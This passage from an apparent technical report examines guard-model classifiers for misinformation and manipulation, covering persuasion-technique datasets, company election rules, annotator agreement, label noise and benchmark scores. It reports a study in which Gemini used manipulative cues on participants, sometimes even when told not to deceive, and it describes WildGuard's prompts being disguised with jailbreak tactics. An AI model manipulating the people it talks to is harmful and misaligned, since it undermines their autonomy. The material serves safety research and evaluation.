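El-Sayed and colleagues focused mainly on AI systems that persuade their own users, but they also included text that a user can pass on word for word, such as messages urging people to vote for a particular party. They excluded general information about how to persuade. By these criteria, (d) and (e) are within the paper's scope, but "What makes a fundraising email effective?" is not, even though the answer might help someone write the same email.

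A text can use one of these mechanisms without being manipulative. The paper includes politeness as a way of building rapport, so a guard that flagged every mechanism would flag almost any competent email. Personalisation ranks lowest because it can make rational arguments more relevant. For example, someone recommending a train might stress its speed to one traveller and its low emissions to another.

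A developer could limit a rule to the two highest-risk mechanisms. The posts in (e) would then count as misrepresentation of identity and perhaps as social pressure, and (d) would count only if the email used something like fearmongering. But El-Sayed and colleagues say the risk ranking is "not an exact science", and other researchers draw the boundary more widely. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes hope, flattery and pity among its manipulation tactics, along with fear and guilt. By that list, a candidate who asked voters to imagine a better future might be using a manipulation tactic.

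### Jigsaw's manipulation classifiers and a later replacement

El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had already fine-tuned language models to detect some of these methods: fearmongering, scapegoating (unfairly blaming a person or group) and alienation (setting "us" against "them"). The paper presents these classifiers as evidence that detection is technically feasible but gives no accuracy figures. It suggests using such classifiers to filter an AI system's outputs, or to reward less manipulative answers during training.

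The classifiers did not become part of Perspective's main public offering. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists attributes such as toxicity, insult, threat and profanity, but none related to manipulation, and refers readers to a separate site for experimental models. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and any manipulation classifier available only through it will disappear too. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and says the company won't directly help users move to another.

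Perspective also illustrates the risk of vague labels. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw gave each attribute a one-sentence definition. Its public definition of toxicity describes a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either part was true. Researchers then used the scores to measure related concepts, such as political incivility. In one study cited in the review, which looked at tweets by members of Congress, the scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels for incivility. "Scapegoating" is at least as open to interpretation as "toxicity", so a classifier for it could easily have the same problem.

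Some of the same Google DeepMind researchers later used a language model as the judge, giving it written instructions and a few examples. In that study, Akbulut and colleagues had the judge look for eight manipulative cues in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and people discussing public policy. The cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. Outside experts in fields such as psychology and political science helped choose them.

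The judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that experts had labelled. It matched ordinary annotators' labels on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The team then had experts label a small sample of these hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and the ordinary annotators.

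Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge had learned a more stable, though conservative, idea of manipulation than the ordinary annotators had. That is possible, but an alpha of 0.15 on a small sample means agreement was only slightly better than chance. It is safer to conclude that people can recognise textbook manipulation and that these written definitions did not settle the borderline cases.

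The experiments also cast doubt on whether a text's methods predict its effects. Participants read or discussed one-sided material and then reported their views. They were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group or raised doubts about their environment. These findings are correlations, which the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, they are a problem for any definition of manipulation that requires a text to be likely to convince. Under such a definition, a clumsy guilt trip that puts readers off might not count, although most annotators would probably recognise the attempt.

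### Persuasion techniques in news articles and speeches

Language researchers have spent years on the related problem of finding persuasion techniques in published text. They have done much of this work through shared tasks, which are competitions where teams build classifiers for the same labelled data. Several of these tasks belong to SemEval, a long-running series of such competitions.

The data began with *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), for which annotators read 451 articles, marked the exact words that used a technique, and named the technique. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) expanded this to 536 articles and 8,981 marked passages. Competitors had to find the passages in one part of the competition and name the technique in a given passage in the other. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) added images and two techniques that apply only to them. *A Corpus of Persuasion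 Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks that followed and adds a new dataset.

| Year | Task or dataset | Material | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original news corpus | English news articles | 18 |
| 2020 | SemEval-2020 Task 11 | English news articles | 14, after merging |
| 2021 | SemEval-2021 Task 6 | Memes | 22 |
| 2023 | SemEval-2023 Task 3 | News in several languages | 23 |
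| 2024 | SemEval-2024 Task 4 | Memes in several languages | 22 |
| 2025 | SlavicNLP shared task | Parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages | 25 |
| 2026 | Corpus by Piskorski and colleagues | Bulgarian and Polish debates, Russian social media | 25 |

Another shared task in 2025 covered manipulation in about 9,500 Ukrainian posts on the messaging service Telegram, with a related list of techniques.

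The current list of persuasion techniques has six groups. Attacks on reputation include name-calling and accusations of hypocrisy. Justifications include appeals to authority, fear, patriotism and values. The other groups are simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording, which includes exaggeration, repetition and loaded language (words chosen for their emotional force).

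Many of these techniques are normal in politics. Piskorski and colleagues found that 50.0% of the sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46.3% of those from Polish ones contained at least one technique. A content policy that treated every technique as a violation would forbid about half of the sentences in these debates. The rate may be lower in routine business, because the debates were about contested subjects such as abortion and the war in Ukraine.

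### How well people and classifiers find the techniques

In a first exercise for the 2019 corpus, four annotators independently marked six articles. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 on which passages used a technique and 0.31 when they also had to name the technique. Gamma accounts for both the position of a passage and its label. The researchers considered these values low, even though they call gamma a pessimistic measure. They also judged the work unsuitable for crowdsourcing because learning all the techniques takes so long.

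In the 2020 competition, annotators' agreement with the final labels averaged about 0.6. Those labels came from combining the annotators' own work, so some agreement was built in.

Annotators agree more easily on broader questions. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 200 articles was propaganda and reached a kappa of 0.85. The paper dropped one of its six individual techniques, "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility), because agreement on it was low. Labels may therefore be more consistent when a policy has annotators judge whether a whole text is propaganda than when it has them identify techniques. Consistent labels can still be wrong for a developer's purpose, because annotators could agree perfectly that an honest campaign leaflet is propaganda.

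Agreement between annotators also depends on the type of text. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), two annotators reached an alpha of 0.76 on posts that mix languages. The most common labels were loaded language (693 instances, averaging about 9 characters) and name-calling (563 instances, averaging about 17). Annotators probably agree more easily on such short, conspicuous phrases than on an argument that misleads over several paragraphs.

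Piskorski and colleagues found the second kind hardest to annotate. To recognise a straw man, for instance, a reader has to remember what the opponent said, perhaps much earlier in the debate. To recognise a false equivalence, the reader has to understand the subject well enough to see why the comparison fails.

Labels also depend heavily on the instructions annotators receive. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), several teams labelled propaganda, with a separate contest for the best annotation guidelines. Agreement, measured by kappa, was on average about 21 percentage points higher within teams than between them. Each team seems to have settled on its own idea of propaganda, which suggests that training can make a team's annotators consistent without giving them the same definition as other teams.

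Classifiers have had limited success with the full list of 23 persuasion techniques. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists and others who check online content. Its classifier for these techniques has a macro F1 of 0.237 and a micro F1 of 0.418 across nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. Macro F1 gives every technique equal weight, while micro F1 gives every instance equal weight, so common techniques count for more. The gap suggests that the classifier does much worse on rare techniques.

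Piskorski and colleagues also tested a simple classifier based on short strings of letters. It received passages known to contain a technique and only had to name it. Macro F1 was 0.19 for Bulgarian, 0.18 for Polish and 0.04 for Russian. These scores are baselines for other researchers to beat, but they show that spelling and vocabulary alone reveal little about most techniques.

### Why technique labels transfer only partly to prompts

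All these datasets consist of finished text, but a guard model mostly reads requests. Prompt (d) contains no loaded language, slogan or appeal to fear, so a technique classifier would find nothing in it, even if the resulting email used these techniques. The classifier would also find nothing in "Write a speech that makes people afraid of immigrants", because the prompt asks for an appeal to fear but doesn't make one.

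A technique classifier is just as likely to make the opposite error and flag a prompt that doesn't ask for persuasion. A student might paste in an inflammatory speech and ask which techniques the speaker used. The classifier would mark persuasion techniques throughout the prompt, although the student is asking for analysis. It could therefore flag the student and miss someone who asks an AI system to write such a speech.

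Even on finished text, the labels do not match what most content policies try to stop. An honest version of the email in (d) might say "Together we can save our hospital, but we need your help by Friday", which contains something like a slogan, an appeal to values and an appeal to time. The ten posts in (e) could be calm and well argued and use none of the 25 techniques, because writing under a false identity is not one of them. A guard trained on these labels would probably flag the real campaign's email more readily than the posts from invented voters.

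The datasets could still be useful for an output guard, or for a policy that forbids particular techniques in particular settings. The labels on the original articles would not apply to prompts, but a developer could reuse the names and definitions of the techniques to write new examples, such as requests for an email that uses false urgency, paired with requests for one that mentions a real deadline.

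### Company rules on campaigning

Because the philosophical line is hard to apply, AI companies have written simpler rules for politics and have since changed them. Under Anthropic's earlier ban on political campaigning and lobbying, candidates could not build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use Claude for targeted political campaigns. Anthropic explained in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it was being cautious because generative AI was still relatively new. In May 2024 it clarified its definitions of campaigning and lobbying but kept the ban.

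By April 2026 the rule focused on deception, and Anthropic prohibited deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content intended to influence political debate, and misleading information about how to vote. The right label for (d) had therefore changed from "violation" to "safe". The label for (e) probably stayed the same, because Anthropic's definition of an influence operation includes fake personas as a method.

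The older rule made labelling easier. An annotator who saw a named candidate and a request for a fundraising email could mark it as a violation without judging whether it was manipulative. The newer rule lets honest campaigns use the system, but the annotator has to decide whether the campaign is deceptive, which a prompt may not reveal. A developer that makes this change also has to find and relabel its old examples, or its classifier will keep learning that campaign emails are forbidden.

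OpenAI separates prohibited from permitted campaign writing by scale. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's products for work that people direct, including internal briefings, translation and "everyday writing". A fundraising email could fit either category, because it is everyday writing for a campaign but may go to a million people. The prompt in (d) does not give the number of recipients.

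OpenAI's own documents also differ. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company's formal policy banned any use for political campaigning, which is much broader than the statement about scaled messaging. An annotator who followed the formal policy would mark (d) as a violation without considering scale. The difference matters less for (e), because OpenAI separately prohibits deception about the origin of AI-generated content.

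Google's position is harder to turn into labels. When Bernard compared the companies in June 2026, Google's elections page mentioned rules against deception in search and advertising and YouTube's rules on election misinformation, but no specific policies to prevent people from creating deceptive content with Gemini. Perplexity prohibited use for political campaigns, and xAI had no clear election policies.

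A request for the email in (d) could thus be a violation at Perplexity, legitimate at Anthropic and uncertain at OpenAI, all in the same year. If a researcher trained a guard model on labelled prompts from all three, the training data would contain nearly identical requests with opposite labels and nothing in the text to explain the difference. Including the relevant policy in each training example, as Llama Guard's template does, would at least give the model a way to tell them apart.

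### Manipulation in risk frameworks and law

Developers also use the word "manipulation" in their risk frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they apply. There it refers to a different problem, because the frameworks are mainly about what a model might be able to do, whereas usage policies govern what people may ask it to write.

On its transparency pages, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under its Frontier Compliance Framework, along with cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The company published that framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. Its other framework, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for manipulation.

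Google's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the report's manipulation results and extend it to nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini tried to change people's views on public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

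The second figure matters for prompt classification because it means that a model can use manipulative methods when the prompt only tells it to argue for one side. An input guard that checked for requests to frighten or shame people would have found none in those prompts.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A manipulative email that uses guilt to get $20 from a reader would probably not be prohibited. The Google DeepMind team chose a lower threshold for harm in its experiments, partly because researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants and partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

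In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured how Gemini influenced the person it was talking to. They did not assess the use of a model to produce manipulative content for influence campaigns, so a model could do well on this test and still write all ten posts in (e) on request.

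## How are training labels made, and how far do annotators agree?

Guard models' training sets are so large that labelling them by hand would be expensive, so developers use language models to write many of the prompts and supply many of the labels. The WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and Qwen3Guard papers each describe this process.

### WildGuardMix: prompts written to fit a label

WildGuard's dataset, WildGuardMix, has a training set and a test set. For most of the harmful training prompts, Rao and colleagues chose the label first, then had GPT-4 write requests to fit it. This method probably produces blatant requests, such as (b), more often than subtle ones, such as a request for an article of true but one-sided anecdotes.

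GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, so that the guard would not flag a prompt for alarming words alone. The example in its instructions was "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" These prompts follow ten patterns, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. None of the ten concerns false claims or persuasion. A second set of harmless prompts discusses sensitive topics, and a question like (a) would belong there.

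The team then disguised 15,750 harmless prompts and 15,778 harmful ones with two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations, such as an invented role or purpose. An elaborate explanation therefore does not by itself indicate the label, which should help with prompts like (c).

Several language models wrote responses, some under instructions to comply and others under instructions to refuse. GPT-4 labelled the responses, and the team reclassified any that did not match the intended label. In the published prompt for GPT-4's classifications, Rao and colleagues ask whether the request should be answered under "reasonable AI assistant policies". The prompt does not define misinformation or any other harm, so the answer for the fundraising email in (d) would depend on what GPT-4 treats as a reasonable policy.

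To check these labels, the team had people annotate 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on whether the prompt was harmful for 92% of items, whether the response was harmful for 82%, and whether the response was a refusal for 95%.

People labelled the whole test set, which began as 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Rao and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and accepted only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a trial task. Three annotators judged each pair. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal.

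A kappa of 0.55 leaves a lot of disagreement. If the annotators marked about half of the prompts as harmful and never chose their third option, "unsure", two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.55 would then mean that they agreed about 78% of the time, and that about a third of the prompts had a two-to-one vote. The team used the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. It also ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where GPT-4 and the majority differed.

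The annotators' instructions define a request as harmful if it asks, directly or implicitly, for content that spreads false information, encourages disinformation or causes material harm through false information. The instructions do not mention persuasion. One worked example is a request for threatening emails, supposedly for research on detecting hate speech. It is labelled "harmful" because the user is still asking for hateful language. By the same reasoning, an annotator would probably mark (c) as harmful, since the user is still asking for a false article.

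### Aegis 2.0: one label for a whole conversation

Ghosh and colleagues collected existing prompts, many from sets designed to test or attack AI systems. They generated responses to 12,168 of these with an early Mistral model, which often complied with harmful requests, and left another 16,880 without a response. Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the material, and each item received at least three labels.

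When a prompt came with a response, the annotators gave the whole conversation one label, and the majority label also became the prompt's label. Ghosh and colleagues reasoned that a conversation is unsafe only if the prompt is unsafe or elicits an unsafe response, and that the prompt should be labeled unsafe in either case.

This rule can mislabel prompts about misinformation. If Mistral had answered (a) by saying that vaccines cause autism, the annotators should have marked the conversation unsafe, and a sincere question would have entered the training data as an unsafe prompt. Rao and colleagues avoided this by telling their annotators to ignore the response when judging the request.

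Responses needed separate labels because a refusal is safe even when the request is not. For conversations that people had marked unsafe, a "jury" of three language models voted on whether the response was harmful. When the team used the conversation's label for the response instead, F1 on two sets of test responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 and from 0.789 to 0.521.

Under the annotation guidelines, annotators should consider tone, context, the speaker's intent, and whether the text makes them uncomfortable. Discomfort is a reasonable sign of a threat or a slur but a poor sign of misinformation, because a request like (b) can be calm and polite.

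Raw agreement among the annotators was about 74%, which is not directly comparable with WildGuard's kappa. The annotators could choose "safe", "needs caution" or one of the unsafe categories. If the 74% refers to the choice between safe, needs caution and unsafe, and annotators used these labels in the same proportions as the final data, kappa would be about 0.56. If it refers only to unsafe against everything else, kappa would be about 0.48. Either figure would be close to WildGuard's 0.55.

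*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) audited the released files and found that 219 of the 1,964 rows in the test file had a prompt that was also in the training data. In 34 of these rows, the test and training labels differed. Another 165 prompts appeared in the training data with both labels. Labelling whole conversations may explain some of the conflicts, because the same prompt could have received a safe response in one conversation and an unsafe response in another.

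Alderete and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence reason for each of the 29,095 training labels they used, and it never refused. For the 165 prompts with conflicting labels, it must therefore have explained both why the prompt was safe and why it was unsafe.

### Qwen3Guard: votes among related models

The training set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is much larger, at 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and the rest responses. The Qwen team collected a few prompts for each harm category and had language models write more like them. To increase variety, the team gave the models keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. The safe prompts included counterparts to unsafe ones, such as the cake recipe.

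Keywords probably work better for explosives than for political falsehoods. Someone who asks about black powder may well want to make a weapon, but the obvious keywords for false political claims are the names of politicians and events, which also appear in honest questions. Unless the safe training prompts include those names too, the guard could learn to flag prompts just for containing them.

Several versions of Qwen then labelled the data, and the team combined their answers by vote. The combined safety labels reached an F1 of over 0.9 against human labels. For the harm category, the team used the models' most common answer, and the report gives no accuracy figure for it. So there is little evidence of how reliably the labels distinguish a political falsehood from, say, an "unethical act".

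The team later split the data in half and used models trained on one half, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, to correct labels in the other. It also translated samples into 15 more languages. The translations probably kept their original labels, so a claim about a historical event would have the same label in every language, even if people in one country still dispute it.

### How much of the data concerns misinformation or manipulation

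Of the three teams, only WildGuard's developers published a count for misinformation, and none published one for manipulation. None reported how far annotators agreed on either category alone.

| Dataset | Size | Misinformation | Manipulation | Overall agreement on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, training | 86,759 items | 5,566 | No category | 92% between GPT-4 and the human majority (prompts) |
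| WildGuardMix, test | 1,725 pairs | 89 | No category | Kappa of 0.55 (prompts) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 items | Bar charts only | Bar charts only | About 74% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million samples | No count | No category | F1 above 0.9 between model votes and human labels |

WildGuard's 5,566 training examples consist of 4,084 requests for false or misleading information and 1,482 for misinformation that causes material harm. The 89 test prompts are split 44 and 45 between the same two categories. With so few prompts, a guard that flagged 90% of them would have a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank it confidently above a guard that flagged 86%.

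Each row of Aegis 2.0 includes a list of categories, so a researcher could at least count the few examples of "Manipulation" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy".

When prompts are realistic, agreement on misinformation is probably lower than the overall figures, because even professional fact-checkers reached a kappa of only 0.38. But people may agree more easily on the many WildGuard prompts that were meant to deserve a refusal.

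### How label noise changes a score

Researchers score a guard by comparing its verdicts with a test set's labels, so a wrong label counts as the guard's mistake. Suppose a guard is perfect but 8% of the labels are wrong at random. GPT-4 and the human majority disagreed at that rate in WildGuard's audit. The table shows the results for two sets of 1,000 prompts.

| | 500 violating prompts | 50 violating prompts |
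|---|---|---|
| Flagged and labelled violating | 460 | 46 |
| Flagged but labelled harmless | 40 | 4 |
| Not flagged but labelled violating | 40 | 76 |
| Not flagged and labelled harmless | 460 | 874 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

When violations are rare, most of the "violating" labels are mistakes. In the second set, 76 of the 950 harmless prompts (8%) are mislabeled as violating, and 46 of the 50 real violations are labeled correctly, which makes 122 "violating" labels in total. The classifier therefore appears to miss 76 of 122 violations, although it missed none.

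If e is the share of wrong labels and p is the share of prompts that truly violate the policy, a perfect classifier's measured F1 is

F1 = 2(1 − e)p / [2(1 − e)p + e]

If 8% of labels are wrong at random and only 1% of prompts violate the policy, even a perfect classifier would have a measured F1 score of only 0.19. A test set sampled at random from live traffic would therefore need almost perfect labels.

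Researchers still use WildGuard's test set. Artificial Analysis ran guards on 1,699 of its items in 2026. About 44% of the test prompts are harmful, so 8% random noise would limit a perfect guard to an F1 of about 0.91 overall. But suppose that someone calculated F1 for misinformation alone, using its 89 prompts and the 945 harmless ones. The same perfect guard would score about 0.66, and the guard would seem to have a weakness in misinformation that it did not have. (The true error rate of these test labels is unknown, and may be lower than 8% because the team checked them more carefully than the training labels.)

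### Which labels are wrong

Annotators disagree mostly about disguised, ambiguous or borderline requests, and seldom about clear ones such as a request for a bomb recipe. For example, when annotators relabelled part of WildGuardMix for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they changed "safe" to "harmful" for 18.7% of the disguised prompts and 7.0% of the others.

Label errors can also lean toward marking safe prompts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a review of 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with its English test labels. The reviewers concluded that the label was wrong in 77% of the cases where the guard had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but in only 3% of those where it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. The mislabelled prompts included paraphrasing exercises, obvious exaggeration and harmless jokes about demographic groups.

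*CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that found errors in the other direction. Its developers reviewed content that their system had flagged despite the original label, and changed a label only when three people all agreed with the system. They report changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat.

Both audits began with cases where the developers' own guard disagreed with the labels, and every correction in the guard's favour improved its score. The corrections may still be right, but neither audit could find cases where the label and the guard made the same mistake. A fairer audit would have people review a random sample of labels without knowing any guard's verdict.

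Some datasets give conflicting labels to copies of the same item, which an auditor can detect without relabelling anything. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examined 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs that each appeared more than once, and found conflicting safety labels for 3,075 of them (28%). The researchers could not tell how many people had judged each pair or why the labels differed.

Systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones. A guard with enough correct examples will mostly learn the right rule even if annotators mislabel a few requests at random. But if they label every request for classroom material on false claims as harmful, the guard will learn to flag such requests. If the same people label the test set, those verdicts will be scored as correct.

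### When models label the data for other models

The influence of one labelling model can spread through several datasets. GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data. When Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury for Aegis 2.0, they compared candidates with WildGuard's labels on 2,000 examples and picked the combination that correlated best. A guard trained on Aegis 2.0's response labels may therefore have inherited some of GPT-4's judgments, even though GPT-4 did not label that dataset. (The prompt labels came from people.)

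GPT-4 also influenced WildGuard's test set. The team inspected items on which GPT-4 and the human majority disagreed, so it could correct mistakes that only the annotators had made. Mistakes that the annotators shared with GPT-4 stayed in the test set, and a guard trained on GPT-4's labels would tend to repeat them.

A vote among models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), but only 90% of the time when they all make the same errors. Qwen3Guard's labels came from several versions of one model family, which probably share many errors. Ghosh and colleagues left out a fourth model because its labels closely matched those of two others, but two of the three models they kept still came from the same company, Mistral.

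Models can share outdated knowledge, so they might all label a true but recent claim as misinformation, and their unanimous vote would make that label look certain. Models can also mislabel misinformation as safe. *SafeLens* (2026), a paper on guards for video, gives an example from an existing training set in which unverified medical claims had the automated label "safe". The SafeLens developers thought the label should be "misinformation".

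Even so, a good model may well be a more reliable labeller than a single crowd worker, at least for harmful prompts in general. GPT-4 agreed with WildGuard's human majority on 92% of prompts, while two human annotators would have agreed with each other on about 78%, by the estimate above. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different samples and a majority label is more stable than one person's.

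Most newer pipelines therefore use models to label most samples and people to label the difficult ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined samples from nine datasets and had three models label each one. The models gave the same safety label and categories for 20,133 samples, and human experts settled the other 12,327 (38%). Some of those disagreements were presumably about the category and not about safety, but a misinformation category depends on getting both right.

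*DT-Guard* (2026) uses several rounds of model votes to decide whether to change a dataset's original label. Experts then review the unanimous changes and remove a sample if they reject its new label. For *Protect* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro relabelled public datasets and the researchers inspected samples of its changes. In each of these designs, some labels that the models agree on get little or no human review, so a mistake shared by all the models could easily survive.

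### The case for keeping annotators' disagreement

Developers could train the guard on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of only the majority label. If all three annotators mark (b) as harmful but only two mark (c), majority labels give both prompts y = 1 in the binary cross-entropy formula, and training pushes the guard's probability for both towards 1. With y = 2/3 for (c), the loss is lowest when the guard gives it a probability of 0.67. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag (c), while one with a threshold of 0.8 would pass it and still flag (b).

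A generative guard can learn the same thing if each annotator's label becomes a separate training example. If a prompt appears once as safe and once as unsafe, the loss is lowest when the guard gives each label a probability of 0.5. The 165 prompts with both labels in Aegis 2.0 have this effect by accident.

Keeping the votes would also reveal decisions that can't be seen in the final labels. In Aegis 2.0, 3,840 items had a majority for "needs caution", which annotators used when they lacked the context to decide. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe, which made 52% of the human-labelled items unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would have raised the share to 65%. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) also used Aegis 2.0, but labelled a prompt unsafe when equal numbers of annotators had chosen safe and unsafe. Two guards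 trained on this dataset could therefore learn to treat doubtful prompts in opposite ways.

This matters more for misinformation and persuasion than for most categories, because annotators often disagree about values rather than facts. They may understand the fundraising email in (d) and still disagree about whether AI systems should write campaign material. A majority label would then record which view was more common among the annotators.

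Three votes per prompt are a poor measure of how divided people are. If half of all possible annotators would call a prompt harmful, three chosen at random would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Hiring ten annotators per prompt would help but would cost more than three times as much. A split can also come from carelessness or a vague instruction as easily as from a real difference of opinion. In those cases, the developer should fix the label or the instruction instead of training the classifier to be uncertain.

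A developer may also not want to train on public opinion. If its policy clearly permits honest campaign emails, an annotator who marks (d) as unsafe has misapplied the policy, and that vote should not count. The argument for keeping votes is stronger for public datasets, whose users have different policies. If a dataset included each annotator's label as well as the majority label, those users could decide how to treat a split. Information about the annotators would make the labels more useful, since twelve people in the United States may divide over a political request differently from twelve people in India.

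## How accurate are the classifiers, and whom do they wrongly flag?

The best guard models reach an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.90 on English test prompts that cover all kinds of harm. Few tests measure misinformation or manipulation separately. In the most detailed of these, about half of the models miss nearly all the misinformation, and those that catch most of it often flag harmless text on the same subjects.

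### Scores for harmful prompts in general

In October 2025, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compared Alibaba's guard models with seven from other developers on seven sets of English prompts. The table shows F1 scores for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and three of the other developers' models. PolyGuard is a guard model for 17 languages.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard | WildGuard | ShieldGemma (9B) |
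|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.741 | 0.721 | 0.821 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.703 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.807 | 0.725 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.995 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.606 |
| WildGuard's test set | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.542 |
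| Average | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.704 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 0.900 for this guard, using the better-scoring mode for each test set. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 0.86, slightly below PolyGuard's. The other guards had only one setting each and would probably have scored higher if the team had also adjusted their thresholds for each test.

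The SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench test sets barely separate the better guards. They consist almost entirely of openly harmful requests, so a guard could score close to 1 by flagging everything. On the other five sets, PolyGuard averages 0.821, Qwen3Guard 0.808 or 0.816 depending on the mode, and WildGuard 0.804. Mislabelled test prompts could easily account for gaps that small.

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA compared Nemotron 3.5 with Qwen3Guard on three sets of prompts. Nemotron 3.5 averaged 0.85 and Qwen3Guard averaged 0.89. The two guards scored almost the same on Aegis 2.0 (0.86 and 0.87), but Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.05 lower on both WildGuard's test set and XSTest. The team also tested Gemma 3, the general language model it had fine-tuned to make Nemotron 3.5. Without that training, Gemma 3 averaged 0.81, higher than Llama Guard 4's 0.76. Much of a guard's performance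 on these tests therefore seems to come from the underlying language model.

Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared guards on 7,232 prompts, of which 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. Each set counts for a third of the headline score, so one XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of one ToxicChat prompt. The comparison reports recall and specificity separately. Specificity is the share of safe prompts that a guard lets through. Two guards with the same F1 can differ widely on these measures.

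None of the three sets is a good test for misinformation. ToxicChat's labels cover toxicity and jailbreaking, so a polite request for a false news article, such as (b), could count as harmless. XSTest checks whether alarming words cause false positives, but a question like (a) contains none.

WildGuard's set includes 89 misinformation prompts. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for guards that need one, but it lists nine kinds of violation, not including misinformation, and treats everything else as safe. A guard that followed this policy perfectly could therefore label most of the misinformation prompts as safe and lose up to 12 percentage points of recall.

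### How the benchmark's policy changes the score

Qwen3Guard's strict mode is 15 points better than its loose mode on the Aegis test set and 12 points worse on OpenAI's. The ranking of two different guards can also reverse between test sets. ShieldGemma is ten points ahead of WildGuard on OpenAI's set and 19 points behind it on Aegis.

This is because the two sets' labels follow different policies. Aegis labels more borderline prompts as unsafe, so a cautious guard scores better on it. OpenAI's labels are more permissive, so the same caution produces false positives. The Qwen team compared precision and recall and found that WildGuard matched the Aegis labels well but was much too restrictive for OpenAI's.

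The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also finds that policies differ more for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some dataset developers let borderline prompts through because they expect the main model to answer safely, while others want to stop risky prompts before they reach the model. The second group would be more likely to label a prompt such as "Explain how vaccines cause autism" unsafe.

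A high benchmark score shows that a classifier's decisions match the labels people gave the test prompts. An operator who permits political campaigning, or wants to stop false medical claims, needs test prompts labelled under those rules. General benchmarks are more useful for ruling out weak classifiers than for choosing among the best ones.

### Poly-Guard's results for misinformation

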